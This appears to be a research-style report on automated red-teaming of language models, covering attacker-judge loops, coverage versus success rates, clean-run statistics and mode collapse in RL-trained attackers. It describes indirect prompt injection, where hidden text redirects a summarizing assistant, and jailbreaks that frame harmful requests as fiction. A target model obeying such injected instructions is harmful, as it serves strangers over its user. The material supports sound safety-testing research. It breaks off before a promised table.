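# Blind spots of language models used as automated red-teamers

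## How one language model red-teams another

In automated red-teaming, one language model writes adversarial prompts to test another, so that a developer can find the second model's failures before users or attackers do. The developer doesn't have to pay people to write the prompts by hand, and the model can produce hundreds of thousands of them. However, the method has systematic blind spots. The attacking model tends to settle on a few styles of attack, its own safety training can make it refuse part of the work, and it may overlook weaknesses it shares with the model being tested. How much these blind spots matter depends on how the testing works and what the developer does with the results.

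The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s when modelling the behaviour of the Soviet Union (the blue team stood for the United States), and the computer security field later adopted it, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). A US presidential executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found that definition vague because it doesn't specify who does the testing, with what resources, or what happens to the findings.

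### The loop

A run begins with a goal, which describes one thing the model under test, called the target, should never do. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt, and the target answers. A judge then decides whether the target failed in the way the goal describes. The judge may be a trained classifier, a fixed rule such as a search for anything formatted like a social security number, or another language model. The judge's score then guides the next attempt or the attacker's training.

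Some of the goals that Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* are harmless. One pairs an instruction to persuade the user to exercise daily with a criterion for the judge, that the answer "urges daily exercise". Giving this advice counts as a failure because the user never asked for it. The instruction comes from an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the target handles for a user, such as a web page or an email.

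Suppose the user wants a summary of an article about railways. The attacker model gets a goal, which is to make the target recommend daily exercise, and a crude sample attack that tells any AI processing the text to do so. It then writes its own version. The testing software inserts that version into the article and gives the article to the target. At first, the target returns only a summary of the article. The software then asks the judge, here a language model, whether the summary urges daily exercise. The score is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes", which is close to 0. On a later attempt, the attacker words the insertion differently, and the summary ends by recommending a daily walk. The score is now close to 1, and the software logs a success. The developer has learned that a stranger's text can redirect the assistant, and that someone might use the same weakness for a harmful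 purpose.

Judge designs vary. For goals that involve unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged the goal-specific score with that of a general moderation classifier, so an attack earned the full reward only if it met its own goal and broke a general policy. *AutoRISE* (2026), a system in which an agent revises the attack strategy as it goes, uses three judge models from different developers (OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek) and counts an attack as a success only when at least two of them classify it as one.

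Researchers usually summarize a run by its attack success rate, which they compute in two ways. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines it as the share of all attempts that produce a failure. Other researchers compute the share of goals on which the attacker succeeds. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), for example, an attack counts as successful if at least one prompt works. The two rates can differ greatly. An attacker that tries each of ten goals a hundred times and succeeds once on each has a success rate of 1% per attempt and 100% per goal.

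### Origins

The method goes back to a team at DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues, and their *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Earlier efforts had relied mostly on people to write the test cases, and work of that kind continued: Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), released 38,961 human attacks in the same year. The DeepMind target was a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, under a different prompt. For the judge, the team took a much smaller version of Gopher and fine-tuned it to recognise offensive replies. (Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, so that it gets better at one task.)

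The first attacker's prompt was only the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The team sampled continuations until it had half a million distinct questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them, or 18,444 questions, although only 2.3% of the questions in the team's comparison sample were themselves offensive.

Perez and colleagues then tried three ways of raising that rate. They put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. They also fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had drawn such replies, and they trained it by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Here the reward rose with the judge's confidence that the chatbot's reply was offensive.

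Without a constraint, such training can collapse onto a single question that always scores well. To prevent this, the team added a penalty for drifting from the attacker's starting point, and minimised α times the penalty plus (1 − α) times the reinforcement-learning loss. At α = 0.3, the weakest penalty they tried, the chatbot answered offensively more than 40% of the time, over ten times the original rate. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it worked well and the attacker came to generate little else.

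The team reused the same half million questions to test for a different failure by changing the judge. It looked for replies that repeated thirteen consecutive words from the training data and found 1,709, and in 821 of these the passage occurred only once in the corpus. Another 100,000 questions, about phone numbers, drew 3,206 replies that contained one, including real mobile numbers. Questions about home addresses produced a single match, "1234 main street", which looked made up, and the team concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid addresses. This is an early case of inferring safety from a test that found almost nothing. The conclusion applies only to questions like the ones the attacker wrote and to addresses that the search pattern could match. Perez and colleagues include the same restriction in their general principle that a run without failures is evidence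 of low risk on the distribution of cases tested.

The team acknowledged other limits. A language model picks up biases from its training data, so as an attacker it is more likely to ask about some topics and groups of people than others, and whole categories may hardly appear among its questions. To compensate, the team generated many questions and used prompts aimed at particular categories. The judge has biases too, and the team worried more about its false negatives than its false positives, because a person can weed out false alarms but will never look at a failure the judge missed. A classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation at all. An outside adversary also needs only one attack to succeed, while the developer has to defend against all of them. The team therefore presented the method as a complement to manual testing and did not claim that it finds every serious oversight.

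They were more optimistic about using the target as its own attacker. They saw this option as an advantage for developers because they expected a large overlap between the target's problems and those the attacker can find. In one case, the attacker asked about a specific entity whose email address the target had memorised.

### Attackers that respond to the target

Later designs differ mainly in how far the target's behaviour shapes the next attack. A prompted attacker that samples once, like the DeepMind team's first one, produces output that doesn't depend on the target at all. Beutel and colleagues describe the attacks this produces as diverse, but far fewer of them work. A more elaborate prompt can help. The starting strategy in *AutoRISE* combines templates for nine attack techniques with eight categories of harm, and a filter then discards unusable outputs, including those that open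 with the attacker's own refusal.

Other attackers revise their attempts. The model's weights stay fixed, but its context holds its earlier attempts, the target's replies and often the judge's scores, which it uses to write the next attempt. *AutoPI* (2026) cites one such system, GOAT, which gives the attacker a short list of named techniques and has it pursue the goal over several turns of conversation. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared a prompted attacker that revised its attempts with one that started afresh each time, giving both the same number of queries. The attacker reached more goals by revising, and its lead was largest when it had many queries.

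An attacker of this kind starts from scratch when the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning stores what worked in the weights, so that the attacker brings it to the next goal. Beutel and colleagues write the aim as

A* = argmax over A of E[ R( M( A(g) ) ) ], with g drawn from the set of goals.

The attacker A turns a goal g into a prompt, the target M answers it, and a scorer R scores the answer. Training looks for the attacker with the highest average score over all goals. *AutoPI* notes that many of the strongest recent prompt-injection attackers come from reinforcement learning.

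R is hard to obtain. The DeepMind team needed one good classifier for one kind of harm, whereas newer systems generate a criterion for every goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses one language model to write a scoring rubric for each goal and a second to apply it. The paper tests two models in the second role, a small open one (Qwen3-8B) and the target itself. Using the target is convenient, but it makes the attacker's reward depend on the target's ability to recognise a bad answer.

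All of this assumes a fixed target. In self-play, the target, now called the defender, trains at the same time as the attacker. Each round starts with a sampled scenario and goal. The attacker submits an attack, and the defender responds. The attacker is rewarded for causing the failure, and the defender for resisting. Once the defender has learned to withstand an attack, that attack stops earning reward, so the attacker has to find another. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender.

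Self-play produces an attacker as a by-product, and that attacker can be strong even without revising its prompts at test time. The attacker from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* runs no iterative search, yet its success rate against the open model Qwen2.5-7B was close to 56%, where an attack counted as successful if at least one prompt worked. The defender from the same game resisted it comparatively well. The researchers expected this because the defender had trained on that attacker's prompts, which also makes the result weak evidence of how the defender would perform against other attackers.

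Gradient-based search is often discussed alongside these techniques, though it involves no attacker model. A program with access to the target's weights calculates how changing each token (the word fragments that a language model processes) in the input would push the target towards a chosen answer, swaps tokens accordingly, and repeats. The resulting strings are often unintelligible or unlike anything a user would type, which is why both Perez and colleagues and Beutel and colleagues distinguish the technique from their own. It is useful in security research because some strings that work on open models also work on commercial ones. It falls outside this report's subject because its blind spots do not come from the habits of a language model.

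### Scale by 2026, and what the results are for

By 2026 AI companies were doing this on an industrial scale. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its self-play attacker, with roughly as much compute as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production GPT-5 model. In November Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that runs on its Claude models. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Anvil broke the cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model it faced, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

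Developers use the results in three places, and a missed failure does different damage in each. The first is the decision whether to release a model, and under what conditions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all run in-house tests before and after release, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The findings can change what is released. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes pre-launch evaluations of a tool that lets the model operate a computer. They showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so before launch the company added new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. If the tests had missed the problem, the tool would have launched without these safeguards. Outsiders would often struggle to notice such an omission, because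 only three of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour.

The second use is safety training. The developer trains the model on successful attacks and rewards it for resisting them, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6. If an attacker never produces a particular attack family (a group of attacks that share a strategy, such as role play), the training it supplies contains no examples of that family, and the model may remain vulnerable to it. This gap can also go undetected in evaluation. GPT-Red supplied part of GPT-5.6's evaluation as well as part of its training, so a weakness to an attack family missing from both would not lower the score on that part of the evaluation.

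The third use is regression testing, a practice from software engineering in which developers keep the tests that once exposed a fault and run them again on every new version, in case the fault returns. Some tools do more than replay old prompts. DART, a commercial product from Vijil, can automatically run an adaptive attacker whenever a team builds a new version of its AI agent, according to the vendor's description in Help Net Security's *Vijil DART tests AI agents for security flaws and policy violations* (2026). Stored tests can only guard against failures that somebody has already found. If the automated attacker misses a failure, it is added to the collection only after other testers or real attackers find it, sometimes when the model is already in use. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and British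 government red-teamers found vulnerabilities in the company's jailbreak filters both before and after deployment.

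## What counts as a blind spot

A red-teaming run can miss a failure by chance, and a second run may then catch it. A blind spot is a failure that the second run would miss too, and probably the hundredth. More exactly, it is a class of real failures of the target that a given attacker and judge would almost never bring to light within any realistic budget. (*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a similar term for something else, the risk that a deployed system meets conditions with too little data behind them.)

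The definition refers to classes of failure because counting failures individually would inflate the tally. A target that obeys one hidden instruction, for example, will probably obey a close paraphrase. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's fixes for earlier failures wouldn't prevent it.

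### The chance of finding a failure

Suppose each attempt has probability q of exposing a given class of failure, and the attempts are independent. All N attempts miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With 10,000 attempts, the chance of discovery is 99.995% at q = 0.001, 63% at q = 0.0001, and about 1% at q = 0.000001. At that last rate, the developer would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance.

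We can split q into three factors: the probability that the attacker writes a prompt of the relevant kind, the probability that the target then fails, and the probability that the judge notices. Suppose the developer of the assistant that summarises articles wants to know whether it obeys hidden instructions written in Welsh. The figures in this table are invented, but with the probabilities in any row, 10,000 attempts would probably produce an empty log.

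| Cause of the empty result | Attacker writes in Welsh | Target obeys | Judge notices | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure doesn't exist | 1 in 10 | never | – | 0 |
| The budget was too small | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | always | 0.000001 |
| The attacker hardly ever proposes such prompts | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2 | always | 0.000001 |
| The attack worked and the judge missed it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.000001 |

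Any attacker will struggle against a target that rarely fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 plainly harmful requests without using any attack technique. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. The prompts were the same both times, so the first test missed those failures only because it sampled too few answers.

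If the attacker hardly ever writes in Welsh, anyone who told it to do so would see the failure within a handful of attempts. With the faulty judge, the log contains about 500 successful attacks that nobody has marked, and a Welsh speaker could find one in minutes. Only these two cases are blind spots, because in both a different attacker or judge would easily find the failure.

Whether something counts as a blind spot is a matter of degree. More attempts would help equally in all three cases where the failure exists, because q is the same in each. But the probability that an attacker proposes a given kind of prompt can be far lower than one in 500,000, and then no feasible number of attempts is enough.

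### Borderline cases

An attacker can have the right idea but word it in a way that rarely works. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million samples. They then had another language model reword the request in 25 ways, none of them meant as an attack. For one rewording, the estimated rate of harmful answers was 19%. An attacker that kept to the original wording would have about a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, while one that picked among the 25 rewordings at random should get one within a few hundred. Whether the failure is a blind spot depends on how often the attacker produces the wording that works, which can't be determined from a list of the topics it covered.

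A similar gap appears among whole attack families. *AutoPI* cites results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When testers restricted the attacker to one family, which forges a conversation's structure, the model withstood it in only 36%. So in at least 24% of scenarios, a attack from that family worked, but the general attacker failed to find it or any other working attack. If the attacker spread its attempts too thinly, a larger budget would close the gap. If it tends to abandon the family after a clumsy first try, it will spend further attempts on other families, and the failures are a blind spot. The two figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is true.

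Some blind spots come from the testing set-up rather than the attacker model. An attacker limited to single messages cannot find a failure that takes a long conversation to produce. This is a blind spot by the definition above, although the remedy is to change the software. The attacker also won't look for a kind of harm that nobody has set as a goal. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted after that year's DEF CON hacking conference that automation frameworks can't decide which kinds of flaw to test for. A better attacker model wouldn't fix this unless somebody also let it choose the goals.

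### Success rate and coverage

Coverage is the share of the target's distinct failures that a red-teaming effort finds. It can be very low even when the attack success rate is high. If a target has twenty distinct failures and an attacker uses only one style of role play, which always works, the attacker's success rate is 100%, by attempt and by goal, but its coverage may be 5%. A second attacker that makes 2,000 attempts and exposes each failure once has a 1% success rate per attempt but 100% coverage.

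Real comparisons show the same pattern, though less starkly. *AutoPI* reports figures from ASPIRE, a project that ran one search that only exploited what had already worked and another that only explored. The exploiting search had a higher success rate, 45.5% against 40.0%, but found 24 unique vulnerabilities, compared with 81 for the exploring search. Defences also rank differently on the two measures. Of the three that ASPIRE tested, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most but removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

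A high success rate per goal may not require a clever attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They gave Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful requests exactly as written and sampled 50 answers to each with the randomness set very high. They counted a request as successful if any answer was harmful, and 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though under a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, which makes it hard to treat either figure as a measure of danger.

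*AutoPI* uses an inequality to show how low coverage can mislead a developer. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacker restricted to family c. A test that tries only the families in a set S measures the lowest R(c) within S, and

min over S of R(c) ≥ min over all families of R(c).

Leaving families out can therefore make the target look more robust than it is, but never less.

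Nobody can compute coverage directly, because that would require a complete list of the target's failures, so researchers use substitutes. *AutoPI* counts the techniques in a published taxonomy that produced at least one success, so a technique missing from the taxonomy doesn't count against the attacker. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt et al., 2026) sorts prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect the request is and how much authority the writer claims. On Llama-3-8B, random search and the paper's own method both reached the maximum harm score of 1.00, but random search filled 5% of the cells and the paper's method filled 63%. The paper calls this percentage coverage, but a cell counts as filled even if the answer in it was harmless. The number of cells with a harm score above 0.5 is closer to what this report means by coverage. Random search found 30 such cells and the paper's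 method found 370. Even so, neighbouring cells may contain the same weakness, and the grid has no axis for language or length of conversation.

### What a clean run supports

Suppose an attacker makes 3,000 independent attempts and the judge records no failure. If the true failure rate per attempt were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^3000. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 0.001, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n attempts with no failure is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might take that as proof of safety.

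*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI testing. A target that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure, and reducing that chance to below 5% takes at least 2,995 prompts. Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. A target that fails on 1% of prompts would pass the same 520-prompt test only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against failures that common.

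The bound holds only if the attempts are independent, and an attacker model's attempts often aren't. If it writes variations on a few themes, each extra variation adds less information. Kaur approximates this effect with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per theme and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 25 prompts per theme and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 attempts count as about 880 independent ones and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%. The correction is larger for an attacker that revises each attempt based on the last, because the whole campaign counts as one trial. If the 3,000 prompts came from 30 campaigns of 100, the developer has 30 trials and can only say that a new campaign would succeed less than about 10% of the time.

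Even with perfect independence, the 0.1% bound applies only to prompts drawn the way this attacker draws them, as Perez and colleagues stated. In Kaur's extreme case, the target fails only on prompts that the tester almost never writes and users almost always do, so the test finds no failures while the failure rate in use approaches 100%. Without some assumption linking the two sets of prompts, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate after release. The link to adversaries' prompts is particularly hard to check, since Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare test prompts with. The bound also covers only failures the judge recognises, so if the judge misses half of all failures, the limit on the true rate doubles.

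Munshi and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-5-Mini. All four search methods they tried on it, including random search, reached a maximum harm score of exactly 0.50 with 15,000 queries each. The team took this as strong evidence of good alignment. It is decent evidence about single-message text attacks of the kinds they tried, but their own method built new prompts by altering old ones, so its queries weren't independent. The identical maximum scores might reflect a consistently cautious target, or something in how the judges score its answers.

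A positive control is one way to find out whether a clean run is informative. The developer runs the same attacker and judge on a model known to have the failure and records how often they find it. Kaur argues that a clean run can't be weighed without this figure, and that testers almost never report it. The developer also needs to know how often the same procedure reports a failure in a model that is acceptably safe. If it reports a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean run cuts the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it reports a failure in 90% of both, a clean run is no evidence either way. A positive control can expose a blind spot only for a kind of failure that the developer already knows about and can demonstrate in a model.

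### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Several groups have tried to estimate more than a bound from a small test. The most direct attempt is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. For each prompt, they measured p, the probability that the target gives a particular harmful answer, which can be small but nonzero even when every sampled answer looks safe. They converted p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. Under fairly general statistical conditions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the team fitted that line and extended it to estimate the score of the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

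The attacker was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse, and it wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and here the same attacker wrote both. It can therefore predict what this attacker would find with a hundred times as many prompts, but not failures on prompts the attacker would never write. Jones and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit, noting that adversaries adapt and that they didn't study the resulting shifts in distribution.

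Angell and colleagues estimate p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They sample from an altered copy of the target that misbehaves more often, then reweight each answer by how likely the original was to give it. But the method requires access to the model's weights, relies on a fallible judge, and starts from a fixed set of prompts.

Other work estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, using an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If many kinds in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably more that haven't turned up at all. The estimate is s/n, where s is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply it to software defects reported by test users. If 2,000 reports include ten defects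 that were reported only once, the chance that the next report reveals a new defect is about 0.5%. They call s/n an upper bound, but this is true only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate fell below the true value in 47% of samples.

Li and colleagues provide a firmer guarantee. Their method keeps a running upper limit on the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure. The developer may check this limit after every session and stop once it is low enough. The method assumes that the sessions are independent draws from real use, that someone can tell a failure from a success, and that a rule decides which failures are new. An extension allows test tasks to differ from real ones if the developer knows how the two distributions differ, but nobody knows this for an attacker model and the adversaries it stands in for.

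Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain that in fuzzing, where a program tests software with generated inputs, how often a bug turns up depends on the generator and can't be used to estimate how often users will meet it. An attacker model is also a generator, and a repetitive one can make s/n misleadingly low. If it finds the same failure in all 10,000 attempts, no failure has turned up exactly once, so s/n, the estimated chance of finding a new one, is zero.

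## Why training for success narrows the attacks

Successful training can make an attacker model repetitive. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded attacks more likely, so if one style of attack succeeds more often than another, the attacker gradually stops using the less successful style, even if it would still have worked. This loss of variety is called narrowing. In its extreme form, mode collapse, nearly every attack is the same. The DeepMind team's attacker, which repeatedly asked about being invisible, had gone a long way toward mode collapse.

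### How the reward favours one style

Several recent attackers learn by group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, the target answers each one, and the judge scores the answers. The algorithm then compares each attack with the rest of its group. An attack with reward r receives the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push.

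Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks and 4 of them succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The formula doesn't depend on how the attacks differ, so four successful near-copies receive the same +1.73 each as four successful attacks from different families.

The formula does help rare successes. If only one attack in 16 works, its advantage is +3.87. But training can reinforce an attack only after the attacker has written it, and if all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. When 15 of 16 succeed, each success gets only +0.26, while the single failure gets −3.87. By that stage, training mostly suppresses failures, so it discourages less reliable styles of attack, which fail more often.

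The push also spreads from one attack to others like it, because the same weights produce them all. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for this effect. If a small training step uses answer j, with advantage A_j, the log-probability of answer i changes by about

η × A_j × (U_i · U_j),

where η is the learning rate and U is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. When the two directions are similar, reinforcing one answer reinforces the other. On mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that pairs of answers using the same solution method were much more strongly linked than pairs using different methods. If attacks behave in the same way, a reward for one piece of role play strengthens role play in general.

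In a simplified example of this narrowing, an attacker starts by using two attack styles equally, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 40%. Each training step multiplies each style's share by exp(success rate), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The ratio of the better style's share to the other's therefore grows by a factor of exp(0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.22, at every step.

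| Training steps | Share of the weaker style | Average success rate per attempt | Chance that 1,000 attacks include a success in the weaker style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 12% | 57.6% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 59.6% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 60.0% | 13% |
| 60 | 0.0006% | 60.0% | 0.2% |

After 20 steps, about 98% of the attacks use the more successful style. The other style would still succeed in four attempts out of ten, but after 60 steps the attacker has almost stopped using it, so any weakness that only this style exposes has become a blind spot. Meanwhile, the average success rate has risen by ten percentage points. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and real training is noisier, runs at a different speed and involves many overlapping styles.

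Styles may not even need different success rates to drift apart. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective itself, the maximisation of average reward, and reject the usual explanation that models collapse because they explore too little. In an idealised model of training, they show that the probabilities p of two outcomes i and j change as

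d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is an outcome's advantage, here its reward minus the average. Because each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability, the more common of two equally good outcomes gets the bigger push, which makes it more common still. In one of their experiments, on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, GRPO put most of the probability on a single region. The effect does depend on worse alternatives, though. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the equation would predict no change. An attacker in training usually has plenty of failures to supply the contrast.

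### What a penalty for drifting can prevent

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, as the DeepMind team did. The standard version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the attacker's output probabilities differ from those of the base model. A weight, β, sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the distribution that gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty:

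best probability of y ∝ (base model's probability of y) × exp(reward of y / β).

If we treat each style's success rate as its reward, the more successful of the two styles above ends up with 55% of the attacks at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1, and 98% at β = 0.05. At β = 0.005, it is about 2 × 10^17 times as common as the other.

Under this formula, two equally successful styles keep the proportions they had in the base model, so the penalty opposes the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. The probability of a style the base model could produce never falls to exactly zero. However, the penalty can't preserve variety when the gap in success is large compared with β. Huang and colleagues prove this more generally for reasoning strategies. For any fixed β, a large enough gap between the best strategy and the second best puts almost all the probability on the best one. The same holds for a related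 penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Raising β also has a drawback, because the attacker keeps the base model's gaps. Suppose the base model writes one in 500,000 attacks in Welsh. With β = 1, training can increase the likelihood of a Welsh attack that always works, relative to an attack that never works, by at most a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which would be enough to make Welsh attacks common if the attacker wrote a few during training.

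A strong penalty can also prevent a model from learning its task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests six penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.3 on a small language model. On one task, PantryPlan, the strongest penalty kept the model's diversity score at 0.93, close to its starting value of 0.91, and the model scored 82.5% when allowed eight attempts per problem. On another task, MathIR, the model scored only 20.7% with eight attempts under the same penalty, while a model that rehearsed its earlier solutions instead of being penalized scored 81.6%. Neither task involves attacks, so the best weight for an attacker could be different.

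### Collapse in trained attackers

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-large to write prompts that would draw false statements from a version of GPT-3. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the answer was false with a bonus for differences among the prompts in a batch. Without the bonus, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

They also removed the bonus in an experiment on toxic text, with GPT-2-xl as the target. Without it, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the answers was toxic, compared with 31% when the bonus was used. Competition between successful styles can't explain a collapse onto prompts that never work, so training an attacker can evidently go wrong in other ways too. The bonus didn't remove all repetition, either. In the experiment on false statements, both attackers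 trained with it wrote mainly about US politics.

Three years later, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found narrowing in much stronger attackers. *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes AdvGRPO, which uses GRPO to train an attacker, either alone or together with a defender. Training raised their 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23% to 79% on held-out goals from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, with only one message allowed per attempt. But the trained attacker almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. A fairly substantial KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, didn't prevent this.

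The team then tried two methods of keeping the attacker's word choice unpredictable. One added a bonus for unpredictability in the first few tokens of each attack. It raised the average distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the attack success rate, measured as a share of goals, from 84% to 73%. The other rebalanced the training updates and changed neither figure noticeably. On reading the attacks, the team found that the bonus had mostly changed the setting. A request might now appear in a documentary or a training course, but it was still presented as part of a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker's strategies narrow because the reward favours whatever framing works reliably and does not encourage alternatives.

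The team's comparison has no figure for the untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much variety the training removed. The instructions may also have narrowed the attacks. Part of the reward depended on the attacker following a prompt that described a strategy, and the team didn't try training with several such prompts.

Narrow attacks may also have limited how much the defender improved. After training alongside the 14-billion-parameter attacker, the defender gave harmful answers to 4.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, compared with 18.8% for the original model. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts circulated online, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender had seen too few kinds of attack. They did not train a second defender against a more varied attacker, which would have tested this explanation.

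### Measuring the loss

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce and quantify this result. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both small open-weight models. This time the attacker's prompt contained no strategies or examples, and the reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so any preference for a style of attack had to come from elsewhere. The KL weight was only 0.005.

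In each of three runs, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful goals and trained on the results. It did this twice, and then the defender trained on a sample of the successful attacks. This cycle ran 12 times, for 24 attacker updates in total.

After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 other goals. An encoder model turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a goal b, let d_b(u) be the average distance between all pairs of valid attacks after update u. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is

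ADR(u) = sum of d_b(u) over all goals / sum of d_b(0) over the same goals,

where update 0 is the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks on each goal are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. Because ADR compares only attacks on the same goal, an attacker can't score well just by having many goals to write about.

The table gives the results of the final checks. First-attempt success is the share of the 26 goals on which the attacker's first attack worked against the original, untrained defender. The last column covers successful attacks from the final training update.

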